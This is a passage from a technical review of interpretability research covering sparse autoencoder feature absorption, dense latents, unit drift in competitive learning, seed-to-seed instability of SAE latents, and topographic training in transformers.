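| Ordinary | 50 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| Matryoshka | 50 | 12.7 | 81.0 |
| HSAE | 50 | 10.2 | 79.9 |
| Tree SAE | 41 | 5.1 | 75.1 |
| AG-SAE | 50 | 9.2 | 86.4 |

All four structured designs show far less absorption than the ordinary SAE, and the differences among them are small by comparison. Shen and colleagues suggest that Tree SAE benefits from having fewer active latents, but this is doubtful because *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in sparser SAEs.

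AG-SAE reverses absorption by splitting a more specific latent's direction into the parts that match its parents and a remainder, then transferring the matching activity to the parents. In the "short" example, this restores the activities from 0 and 1.41 to 1 and 1. Applied once to a trained SAE, the step reduced absorption from 42% to 28%. The average number of active latents rose by only 0.03 and reconstruction barely changed, so much of the absorption was avoidable.

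The learned relations are less certain than the drop in absorption. With 24 artificial features, AG-SAE found every correct set of parents, while HSAE and Tree SAE found none of the eight sets with two parents. In Gemma-2-2B, where the true relations are unknown, about 70% of AG-SAE's sampled relations passed all three checks for stability on new text, redundancy and meaning. The figure was 51% for HSAE and 19% for Tree SAE.

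### Real features that win often

Sparsity also makes latents that are active on many inputs look suspect. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied "dense" latents, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of all the dense latents from Gemma-2-2B's activations in one layer and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The dense latents therefore come from the model's activations, not only from the training of the SAE.

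Many dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's latents cannot be negative, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two of them, and one of the two can be active on almost any token. Some dense latents tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others distinguished nouns, verbs and other content words from function words, or promoted next tokens with a particular first letter. Removing the direction of one latent changed how uncertain the model's predictions were, which is causal evidence that the model uses that direction.

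Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even the real dense features may not correspond to single latents, because they are present together so often that other combinations of the same directions would reconstruct the activations equally well.

Rules that push for equal use, such as DeSieno's conscience, would penalise dense latents even when they represent real features. A tight limit on active latents has a similar bias. A feature present on 30% of tokens takes up a place on each of them, so absorbing it frees far more places than absorbing a rare feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the latents for the most frequent features were damaged most when this limit, k, was too low.

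## Do units keep the same role during training and across runs?

A unit's label can become wrong if the unit drifts, meaning that its role changes as training continues. The label may also not apply to a second training run, even one identical except for its seed, because that run may produce units with different roles. Two runs can also find the same features in a different order. An SAE's latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one run may do the same job as latent 900 in another. This is harmless, because researchers only have to match up the latents before comparing them.

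### Endless recoding

In competitive learning, units can drift forever even when the same inputs repeat. Suppose two units have single weights of 0 and 10, and the learning rate η is 1, so the winner jumps to each input. The inputs 4, 0, 6, 4 and 10 repeat in this order.

| Input | Winner | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unit 1 | 4 and 10 |
| 0 | Unit 1 | 0 and 10 |
| 6 | Unit 2 | 0 and 6 |
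| 4 | Unit 2 | 0 and 4 |
| 10 | Unit 2 | 0 and 10 |

The weights return to 0 and 10 after each round, so the cycle repeats. Unit 1 wins on the input 4 the first time, and unit 2 wins on it the second time. With four units, one at each of the four distinct inputs, the weights would never change.

*Self-Organizing Neural Networks for Stable Control of Autonomous Behavior* (Grossberg, 1993) reviews two results from 1976. Learning is stable if there are not too many input patterns, or clusters of patterns, for the number of units. With arbitrary inputs, learning can become unstable, and the model "could forget your parents' faces". *Competitive Learning* (Grossberg, 1987) applied the instability result to all the models that Rumelhart and Zipser had described. Features of text probably far outnumber the units in most layers of a language model, so the stability guarantee would not apply to those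 layers.

Carpenter (1992), in *Neural Network Models for Pattern Recognition and Associative Memory*, traces the instability to two causes. First, the unit that best matches an input may still match it poorly, so an outlier can overwrite what that unit had learned. Second, each update moves the winning unit toward the current input and weakens the trace of earlier ones, so the unit can end up far from its original role even if learning is very slow and every input matches it well.

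### Slower learning, or a test before learning

The simplest remedy is a small or falling learning rate. With a small η, the two units in the example settle near 2.7 and 8, the averages of the inputs they win, and unit 1 continues to win the input 4. But Carpenter notes that slow learning needs many presentations of each pattern. Stopping learning altogether prevents the network from adapting to new inputs, and its units may have drifted before then. Grossberg adds that a brain that keeps learning in adulthood cannot rely on switching learning off.

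These objections matter less for a language model. Developers train it in many small steps and then freeze the weights, so a unit's role cannot change while the model is in use. If they train the model further, however, labels made for the old version may not fit the new one.

Grossberg's own remedy was adaptive resonance, which adds a test before any learning takes place. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, describe a version for inputs made of features that are either on or off:

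1. The input activates a set of feature detectors, and the category unit with the largest total input wins.
2. The winner sends back its template, the set of features it has learned to expect. Detectors outside the template fall silent, which leaves only the features that the input and the template share.
3. The network compares these shared features with the whole input. If their share reaches a threshold called vigilance, the winner learns. If not, the network silences the winner for this input and tries another category.
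4. If no existing category passes the test, an unused unit starts a new one.

With I for the input's features, V for the template's and ρ for the vigilance, the test in step 3 is

|I ∩ V| / |I| ≥ ρ

Carpenter and Grossberg compare a pair of three-feature patterns with a pair of 31-feature patterns. The patterns in each pair differ in one feature, so the match is 2/3 (0.67) for the short patterns and 30/31 (0.97) for the long ones. At a vigilance of 0.8, the network would separate the short patterns and put the long ones in the same category.

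When a winner learns, its template keeps only the features it shares with the input. In this version, a template can therefore lose features but never gain them, so it can change only a limited number of times. Outliers cannot overwrite it because they fail the test.

In a later article also titled *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1993) explain that low vigilance produces broad categories and very high vigilance produces one category per example. They also argue that a person can read the templates of a related network as if-then rules, while backpropagation often mixes several rules in the same weights because it lacks competition. This is an early form of the hypothesis that competition makes networks readable. But like winner-take-all, the network can represent only one cause per input. It also cannot add categories for new inputs once it runs out of unused units.

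Top-k layers have no such test, since the k units with the largest scores win even if they match the input poorly. The nearest equivalent in SAEs is resampling dead latents, which resembles step 4 but does not protect the current winners from outliers.

### Inhibition that adapts too slowly

Inhibition that changes during learning can make units drift too. In *Dynamics of Learning in Recurrent Feature-Discovery Networks* (1990), Leen analysed networks of units that follow Oja's rule. Without inhibition, every unit would settle on the direction in which the inputs vary most. Lateral connections with an anti-Hebbian rule push the units toward different directions. In the simpler of Leen's two models, these connections affect how the units learn but not how active they are.

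Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the variances of the inputs along two such directions. The solution with one unit on each direction is stable only if

C > 1/(λ₁ + λ₂) and d > (λ₁ − λ₂)²(λ₁ + λ₂)/(λ₁² + λ₂²)

where C sets the strength of the inhibition and d is the speed at which the lateral connections adapt, compared with the input weights. If the variances are 2 and 1, C must exceed 0.33 and d must exceed 0.6. When d is too low, the inhibition lags behind the units it should separate, and their weights start to oscillate. The units can then keep changing roles although the statistics of the inputs never change.

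Leen also found stable solutions in which each unit responds to a mixture of the two directions. When these exist alongside the correct solution, the starting weights determine which one the network reaches. Weak features are especially hard to separate. For two features with variances of 0.02 and 0.01, C would have to exceed 33.

In this model, the plane that contains the two directions was always stable. The units' own directions reliably ended up in that plane, even when they oscillated or mixed within it.

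Softmax and top-k layers have no lateral connections that could lag in this way. But other slowly changing controls, such as the running average of wins in DeSieno's conscience mechanism, could in principle cause similar trouble.

### Two runs, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order but with different starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by cosine, the overlap between two directions scaled to length 1. They paired the latents once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

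By this standard, two top-k SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30%. On the small model, agreement fell when the SAEs had more latents or a larger k, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an activity penalty agreed with each other more than top-k SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

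Even across nine training runs of an SAE for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents from any one run had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss an interpretable feature.

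### Which latents come back

In a larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the SAEs' starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, meaning a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

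The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. This figure is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because it comes from a different model and a looser test that leaves out the encoder. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of SAE with 16,384 latents each.

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
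| Activity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK, which lets the number of winners vary between tokens, was no more stable than ordinary top-k. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the hard limit on active latents is the main source of the instability. Better reconstruction alone does not explain why JumpReLU was more stable. With 93 active latents, it explained as much variance as top-k did with 80, but had a third as many unstable latents.

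A possible reason is the advantage of early winners in top-k training, which lets small differences in the starting weights determine which latent learns which feature. With an activity penalty, every latent with a positive score can learn. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation directly.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The two groups also differed in content. "Substring" occurred in 39% of the automatic descriptions for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% of those for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones.

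Switching off unstable latents also did much less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than switching off stable ones, even with four times as many unstable latents switched off to allow for their lower activity. But these results are averages over all text, so a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour could have almost no effect on them even though a safety researcher would want to find it.

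As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still got high scores for their automatic descriptions, but few were stable across seeds. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned, and reappearance across seeds is stronger.

### Does longer training settle the roles?

Longer training reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. As Gerasimov and colleagues trained their top-k SAEs on more tokens, from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

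They also built a new SAE from latents that had reappeared in many runs, then trained it briefly. Some of these latents drifted toward directions that reappear less often, which suggests that the less reproducible directions help reconstruction.

Neither result comes from tracking individual latents through an ordinary training run, so the share of unstable latents could stay constant while individual latents keep changing roles. Both results also come from SAEs trained on a finished model, so they provide little evidence about how a transformer's neurons drift while it learns. For MoE models, the closest evidence is the recovery experiment by Xu and colleagues, but it did not measure whether the neglected expert's specialty stayed the same.

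### The same region with different axes

Unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same part of the model's activation space. A subspace is all the points that can be reached by combining a group of directions, such as a plane within a room. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main subspace of one run's unstable latents fitted the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as it fitted that run's own.

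The two-feature example shows how this can happen, because the axis pair and the diagonal pair of latents span the same plane. Leen's units likewise converged to a stable plane, but not always to stable directions within it.

To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Crowding many features into few dimensions is enough to produce unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this result does not prove that crowding explains every unstable latent in a language model.

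The shared region in GPT-2 was also large. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of the squared length of an average direction, so knowing that a feature lies in the shared region narrows down its direction only a little.

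### Making the runs agree

Some researchers have tried to make SAEs more consistent by restricting their weights. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require each latent's encoder weights e and decoder direction d to satisfy e·d = 1. Leaving biases aside, an input that consists only of the latent's direction at strength a then gives the latent an activity of exactly a. Training adjusts a free vector z, from which the method computes

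e = z + d(1 − z·d)/‖d‖²

In ordinary SAEs, many latents had a value of e·d near zero. This value correlated with how closely a latent matched one in another SAE (0.65) and with its interpretability score (0.32). In a test on Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents and k = 20, decoder directions were more similar across seeds in aligned SAEs than in ordinary ones, and the difference appeared early in training.

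Aligned training also left almost no latents dead, which may account for part of this gain. A dead latent can stay close to its random initial direction, which another run is unlikely to match.

The constraint does not prevent feature absorption. In the earlier example, the "starts with S" latent had the encoder f₁ − f₂ and the decoder f₁, whose product is 1. The merged "short" latent had the encoder √2f₂ and the decoder (f₁ + f₂)/√2, whose product is also 1. Both faulty latents meet the constraint, so two aligned SAEs could both learn the same faulty latents.

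Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the weights. They trained top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M and compared three seeds. The penalty raised the proportion of live latents shared across seeds from under 2% to about 35%, using much the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose.

However, the penalty eliminated about 90% of the latents. In the SAE that Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely, with k = 40, only 1,699 were left. If 35% of those were shared, about 600 latents were reproducible, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty. So the number of reproducible latents seems to have increased, but by a much smaller factor than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, though they did not test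 this. If they are right, most of the benefit comes from having fewer units, which fits the classical condition that the number of units should be close to the number of groups.

The surviving latents also seemed better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change its output. The success rate was 13.0% with the penalty and 6.3% without. But the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, because they had no valid description. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

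### Agreement from a shared starting point

In 2025, Thomas Fel and collaborators introduced archetypal SAEs, which restrict each latent's direction to a weighted average of data points. They reported that this restriction made the learned directions much more stable across runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes that the restriction caused the stability. Both archetypal runs in the original comparison started from the same k-means cluster centres, so they may have agreed at the end only because they never moved far apart.

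The critics distinguish stability, where two runs end up alike, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points become more alike during training. To test whether agreement between runs came from the archetypal restriction or from a shared starting point, they switched off the restriction in one condition and started an ordinary top-k SAE from the same k-means centres in another. They concluded that the restriction did not speed up stabilization and that the shared starting point explained most of the agreement.

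A shared starting point can still be useful, because two laboratories that use it may get similar latents and can then compare their labels. But agreement between their latents is not independent evidence that the features are real. In the extreme case, repeating a run with the same seed and settings gives perfect agreement but no new information.

The same caution applies to comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. Earlier success in matching latents across its layers may therefore be partly due to the shared seed.

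### What a single run can support

Low agreement between runs can have several causes. One run may have reached a worse solution, which can happen in competitive learning when the starting weights are poor. Comparing the runs' errors would reveal this. If the errors are equal, the runs may have divided the same region along different axes, and the training objective favors neither division.

The third possibility is that there are more features than latents and each run finds a different selection. Suppose a model has 1,000 common features, which every SAE finds, and 10,000 equally useful rare ones. An SAE with 2,000 latents finds all the common features and a random 1,000 of the rare ones. Two such SAEs share on average only 100 rare features, so 55% of their latents match, although every latent is correct. With 4,000 latents each, only about 48% match. Paulo and Belrose found lower agreement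 in wider SAEs, but this does not by itself show that the latents are wrong.

Adding the unmatched latents of one run to the other can help distinguish different selections from different axes. The reconstruction error should fall clearly if these latents represent missing features, and much less if they only redescribe the same region. The latent for country names in court citations looks like a missing feature, while the shared region that Gerasimov and colleagues found suggests different axes. Both may occur in the same SAE.

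When single latents vary across runs but their subspace recurs, researchers can still make claims about the subspace. For example, they can remove the whole subspace and measure what the model can no longer do. But a label for one latent within it describes that SAE, and another run might divide the same information differently.

Even two matched latents can behave differently. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, the angle between the axes and the diagonals in the two-feature example. Those two solutions would count as a match, although one represents separate features and the other represents combinations of them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends supplementing the decoder cosine with an output test, which compares the effects of the same edit in both SAEs. On the vision model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs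 that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. It is still unknown whether a feature that passes would also keep its name.

Agreement across seeds cannot prove that a latent is correct either, because some errors are systematic. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed, so the same error may appear in many runs. A latent that reappears across independent seeds is less likely to be an accident of one run, but a researcher still has to test what it responds to and what it does.

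Claims that a feature is absent are the hardest to support. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features to check claims such as "the model will never lie." If training with another seed can reveal interpretable features that the first run missed, one SAE cannot provide such a list. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, and note that broad groups of related features may be more stable than single features.

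## Does arranging units on a map reveal structure or create it?

A unit's position in an ordinary layer has no meaning, because two units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Some researchers instead give each unit a place on a sheet and train neighbouring units to respond similarly. If units that respond to faces gathered in one area and units that respond to scenes in another, a person could interpret the layer one region at a time. But the arrangement may come from the training rule rather than from anything the network has learned.

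### How a self-organizing map learns

The units of a self-organizing map (SOM) usually sit on a two-dimensional grid. For each input v, the unit s with the nearest weights wins, as in k-means. Every unit r then learns, at a rate that depends on how far it is from the winner on the grid. Molle and Claussen (2006), in *Investigation of topographical stability of the concave and convex Self-Organizing Map variant*, use the rule

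Δwᵣ = ε gᵣₛ (v − wᵣ), with gᵣₛ = exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here ε is the learning rate, d is the distance between the two units on the grid, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. For the winner, g is 1, which gives the ordinary winner's rule. At σ = 1, a unit next to the winner learns at 61% of the winner's rate, and a unit two steps away learns at 14%.

Molle and Claussen explain that the neighbourhood has to start wide and shrink over time. At a width of σ = 5, a unit five steps away still learns at 61% of the winner's rate, so each input moves a large part of the sheet and the sheet spreads over the data in one piece. At σ = 0.3, an adjacent unit learns at only 0.4% of the winner's rate, which is almost pure winner-take-all. Molle and Claussen found that maps of 10 × 10 units needed a much lower learning rate to stay in order when σ was below about 0.3.

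A SOM therefore combines competition with cooperation. Units compete to win, but each win also makes neighboring units more like the winner, so they are less likely to develop distinct roles.

### How the map distorts the data

K-means lowers a single error, so a researcher can compare two solutions and keep the better one. The natural counterpart for a SOM is the distortion measure

V = ½ × the average over all inputs of Σⱼ gⱼₛ ‖v − wⱼ‖²

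which counts the winner's squared distance from the input in full and its neighbours' distances in part. Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Self Organizing Map algorithm and distortion measure*, proved that when inputs come from a continuous distribution, the maps on which the algorithm settles generally do not minimise V. The difficulty is that changing a unit's weights also changes which inputs it wins. In k-means, an input on the boundary between two units is equally far from both, so switching its winner leaves the error unchanged. In a SOM the two units have different neighbours, so the switch changes V, and the learning rule ignores this. If two runs produce different maps of the same data, an interpreter has no score, built into the method, that decides between them.

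Maps can also twist. Siddiqui and Georgiadis (2019), in *Global Collaboration through Local Interaction in Competitive Learning*, tested an extreme case in which only the winner and its immediate neighbours learned from each input. The inputs were points spread evenly over a square. When all units started at the same point, every map unfolded correctly. When the units started at random points, some maps became twisted or folded and stayed that way for thousands of rounds of training. Larger maps tangled more often. A neighbourhood that starts wide but shrinks too fast should carry the same risk, because purely local learning then has to repair the disorder that remains.

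At a twist, adjacent units respond to very different inputs, and similar inputs go to distant parts of the map. An interpreter would see a sharp boundary between two categories, or two separate areas for one concept, although the square contains no categories. A useful check is whether the two best-matching units for each input are adjacent on the grid. By this measure, tangled maps had up to 20 times the error of untangled ones.

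Areas on the map also underrepresent common inputs and overrepresent rare ones, relative to how often they occur. Molle and Claussen cite a classical result that in one-dimensional maps with many units, the density of units is proportional to the density of inputs raised to the power 2/3. Suppose two ranges of equal length contain all the inputs, and one is eight times as crowded as the other. Units in the crowded range are only four times as dense, since 8 to the power 2/3 is 4, so that range has 89% of the inputs but 80% of the units.

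Units on a flat grid also have too few neighbours to preserve all the close relationships in data with more than two dimensions. Suppose the data points form a cubic lattice and each has its own unit on a square grid. A point inside the lattice has six nearest neighbours, but a unit has only four adjacent units, so at least two of the six neighbours must be placed farther away. In a ten-dimensional lattice, at least 16 of the 20 nearest neighbours must be. Because the map separates similar inputs in this way, an interpreter might give different labels to areas whose inputs hardly differ. A language model's activations can vary in hundreds of directions, so closeness on a flat map can show only a small part of their similarities.

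Even a well-ordered map can contain units that match none of the data. Siddiqui and Georgiadis point out that when the data form separate clusters, some units end up in the gaps between them and never win. Their weights can look like a blend of two categories, which a reader could mistake for an intermediate concept.

### Building a map into a transformer

A SOM, like an SAE, can describe a finished network. Topographic training instead builds the map into the network, so it can change what the units do.

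Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a 12-layer language model whose attention and MLP layers each had 784 output units on a 28 × 28 grid. Besides the usual loss for predicting the next token, each layer had a spatial loss:

SL = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

The list r contains the correlation between the activities of each pair of units, and d contains the inverse of each pair's distance on the grid. The loss is 0 when correlation rises linearly with inverse distance and ½ when the two are unrelated. Suppose units A, B and C are in a row. Their inverse distances are 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and ½ for A and C. Correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 give a loss of 0, and so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. The loss therefore depends on how correlation changes with distance, not on how strong the correlations are overall. To save computation, Rathi and colleagues calculated the loss in five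 randomly chosen neighbourhoods at each training step.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues applied almost the same loss to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model for video, sound and text. Their version, Topo-Omni, puts the units from all its layers on one continuous sheet. They trained it on 4,364 videos, with the original model's captions as targets.

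*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) compared weights instead of activities. For each input connection, the weights of all the units on a sheet form an image. The spatial loss is lower when this image resembles a blurred copy of itself, so neighbouring units develop similar weights. Deb and colleagues used this loss in image classifiers and in language models with about 125 million parameters.

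In *Topoformer*, Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025) used local connections instead of an extra loss. An attention head normally compares two tokens by multiplying matching entries of two vectors, a query and a key, and adding up the products. Topoformer instead multiplies each key entry by the sum of a local pool of query entries, and computes each output of the attention layer from nearby entries only. Local connections alone did not produce strong maps, so Binhuraib and colleagues also gave the output connections large positive starting weights.

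None of these four designs contains lateral inhibition. They make neighbours share activity, weights or connections, and Topoformer depends on excitation. The correlation loss in TopoLM and Topo-Omni does reward units for being less alike the farther apart they are, but no unit suppresses another. The results therefore provide little evidence about competition, only about the other half of the self-organizing map, the cooperation between neighbours.

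### What the maps cost and what they contain

The table compares each topographic transformer with a similar model that has no map.

| Model | Test | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | BLiMP (judging grammar) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM | GLUE (language understanding) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Topoformer, 1 layer | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Topoformer, 16 layers | GLUE | 76.9 | 75.3 |
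| Topo-Omni | OmniBench (image, sound and text) | 43.7% | 43.8% |

TopoLM's loss on new text rose from 2.966 to 3.075, which raised perplexity from 19.4 to 21.6, or about 12%, though Rathi and colleagues describe the drop in performance as virtually nil. The 16-layer Topoformer and its control in the table have only one attention head per layer. An ordinary model with several heads scored 78.1, so part of Topoformer's full drop in performance comes from giving up the extra heads. In TopoNets, the drop depended on the strength of the spatial loss. One image classifier lost 3% of accuracy and the most strongly topographic one lost 25%, while the smaller language models performed about as well as their baseline on BLiMP.

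All four groups found clusters that a person can name. In TopoLM, units that responded more strongly to verbs clustered in some areas and units that responded more strongly to nouns in others. Rathi and colleagues measured this clustering with Moran's I, which compares each unit's value with its neighbours' and is near 0 for a random layout and near 1 for a very smooth one. The value was 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in the control.

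In a second set of words, Moran's I for the difference between verbs and nouns was 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract words. The same spatial loss shaped the layout in both cases, so the loss alone cannot explain why the two values differ. The map seems to reflect a distinction between verbs and nouns that is clearer in the model for concrete words.

Topoformer had distinct areas for animate and inanimate subjects and for concrete and abstract meanings, but only weak ones for grammatical contrasts. In a TopoNets image classifier, the areas for faces and bodies largely overlapped, while scenes had a separate area. The TopoNets language models had clusters of units that draw on short or long stretches of text. Topo-Omni had areas for faces, scenes, written words, speech and voices, among others.

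### Does the spatial loss create the specialists?

In the most informative control, AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned the same original model on the same videos without the spatial loss. This model had about as many units that preferred faces, speech or other categories as the model trained with the spatial loss, and their preferences were about as strong, but the units were scattered across the sheet. The spatial loss therefore mainly changed where the selective units were.

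The units in these areas also weren't strict specialists. For faces, the selectivity score d′ was 0.36, where 0 means no preference. If responses to faces and to other things follow bell curves of equal width, a random face produces a stronger response than a random non-face only about 60% of the time.

Topo-Omni's design may explain why the map did so little harm to the model's performance. After each layer, a matrix W maps the activations onto a sheet of units, and the inverse matrix maps them back. The rest of the model therefore receives the same activations for any invertible W. Suppose two neurons have uncorrelated activities a and b with equal variance. If one sheet unit carries 0.6a + 0.4b and its neighbor carries 0.4a + 0.6b, the two units have a correlation of 0.92, yet the inverse recovers a and b exactly. In principle, training could satisfy much of the spatial loss by blending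 neurons this way. This would make the map smooth without changing how the model works, but each sheet unit would be more mixed than the neurons behind it. It is unknown how much of Topo-Omni's map arises this way.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the map to look for unknown regions in the human brain. They grouped segments of film by meaning and by their effect on the sheet, then examined brain scans of people who had watched the same films. They report one network for animals and one for natural landscapes. But all 135 animal segments came from one film and all 105 landscape segments from another, so the brain responses could also reflect the music, pace or camera work of those films.

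Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, raise a more general objection. If a loss rewards nearby units for being alike and distant units for being different, successful training must produce clusters, so finding them is not a discovery. They therefore tested two losses that apply only to immediate neighbours on an 11 × 11 grid in small image classifiers, with ten starting points for each setting.

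A loss that penalised differences between neighbouring units' weights produced smooth maps, but one that penalised differences between their activities did not. The networks reduced the activity loss partly by making some neighbours near-duplicates, while leaving others unrelated. At the strongest setting on handwritten digits, about 21% of all pairs of units had a correlation near 1 under the activity loss, compared with 12% under the weight loss.

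The choice of loss also affected what the units responded to. On the digits, the weight loss produced more units whose responses increased toward the edge of the image, while the activity loss produced more that responded more strongly to the centre. The designer's definition of similarity can therefore affect what the units in a topographic map respond to, as well as how they are arranged.

Deb and colleagues found that smoother networks, in which neighbouring units are more similar, represented information in fewer effective dimensions and tolerated the removal of small weights better. When the spatial loss was strong, they could also shrink a language model's spatial weight sheets by 80%, which reduced its total size by 19%, with little loss of performance. They present this as efficiency, but it also means that many units were partly redundant, whereas the hypothesis about competition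 predicts units with separate roles.

### Clearer circuits without clearer neurons?

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested directly whether a map makes a network easier to interpret. They trained vision transformers on 100 classes of images, with a penalty on the difference between the weights of adjacent units:

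L = α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖², summed over adjacent units i and j

They call this TopoLoss, but it differs from the loss that Deb and colleagues introduced under that name. They also credit TopoNets to researchers other than Deb's group. They trained three networks at each of three strengths.

Their main test was activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a network into another. For each of 20 classes, they chose the 16 neurons that the class activated most. They copied these neurons' activity from an image of the class into the network while it processed an image of a different class, and measured how much the class score changed. They divided this change by the change from copying the activity of 16 random neurons.

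| Measure | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching ratio | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Average spacing of the 16 neurons (random: 10.62) | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Neuron selectivity (maximum 1) | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Active SAE latents per token | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |
| Dead SAE latents | 0.2% | no reliable change | 3.8% |
| Classification accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

Ranka and colleagues conclude that topographic training concentrates causal influence in local clusters without making single neurons more selective. The finding about single neurons is more secure. Selectivity stayed flat at every penalty strength, and their SAE latents showed no gain either. The score measures only selectivity for whole classes, so it could miss neurons that had become more selective for textures or parts. But the penalty does not reward neurons for having a single meaning, so a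 flat result is expected.

The evidence for clusters is weaker. Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 neurons by activity, not by position, and those neurons were only 6% closer together under the strong penalty than in the ordinary network. Their average spacing was 9.95, compared with about 2.1 for a compact 4 × 4 patch, so they were spread over most of the sheet.

The weak penalty makes a spatial explanation even less likely. It produced more than half of the rise in the patching ratio, yet the change in spacing was too small to distinguish from chance. Something other than location must have contributed, such as a change in how strongly the most active neurons affect the output. Highly active neurons also have more influence than random ones in the ordinary network, which has no map and a ratio of 1.68.

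The number of networks is also small. All three strongly topographic networks had ratios well above the average for ordinary networks, at 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, but a test comparing the averages for the three seeds gave p = 0.082, which is not significant by the usual standard. The much smaller p-value that Ranka and colleagues emphasise comes from treating 60 combinations of class and seed as separate observations, although they came from only three networks at each strength. In a smaller transformer, with one seed per setting, the ratio was 1.19 without the penalty, 1.42 with a weak one and 1.12 with a strong one.

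The SAE results are hard to interpret because Ranka and colleagues describe a top-k SAE with k = 32 but report more than 1,100 active latents per token. Either they counted latents before the top-k selection or they used a different kind of SAE. With 2,048 latents in total, more than half would be active on every token, which is not a sparse description.

They also take the rise in dead latents as a sign of more specialised features, though a dead latent doesn't represent any feature. A simpler explanation is that similar weights left less variety for the latents to describe, since the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance fell from 167 to 142. Lower accuracy may also have contributed, since accuracy statistically accounted for 72% of the variation in active latents across the nine networks.

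### A rule that draws its own picture

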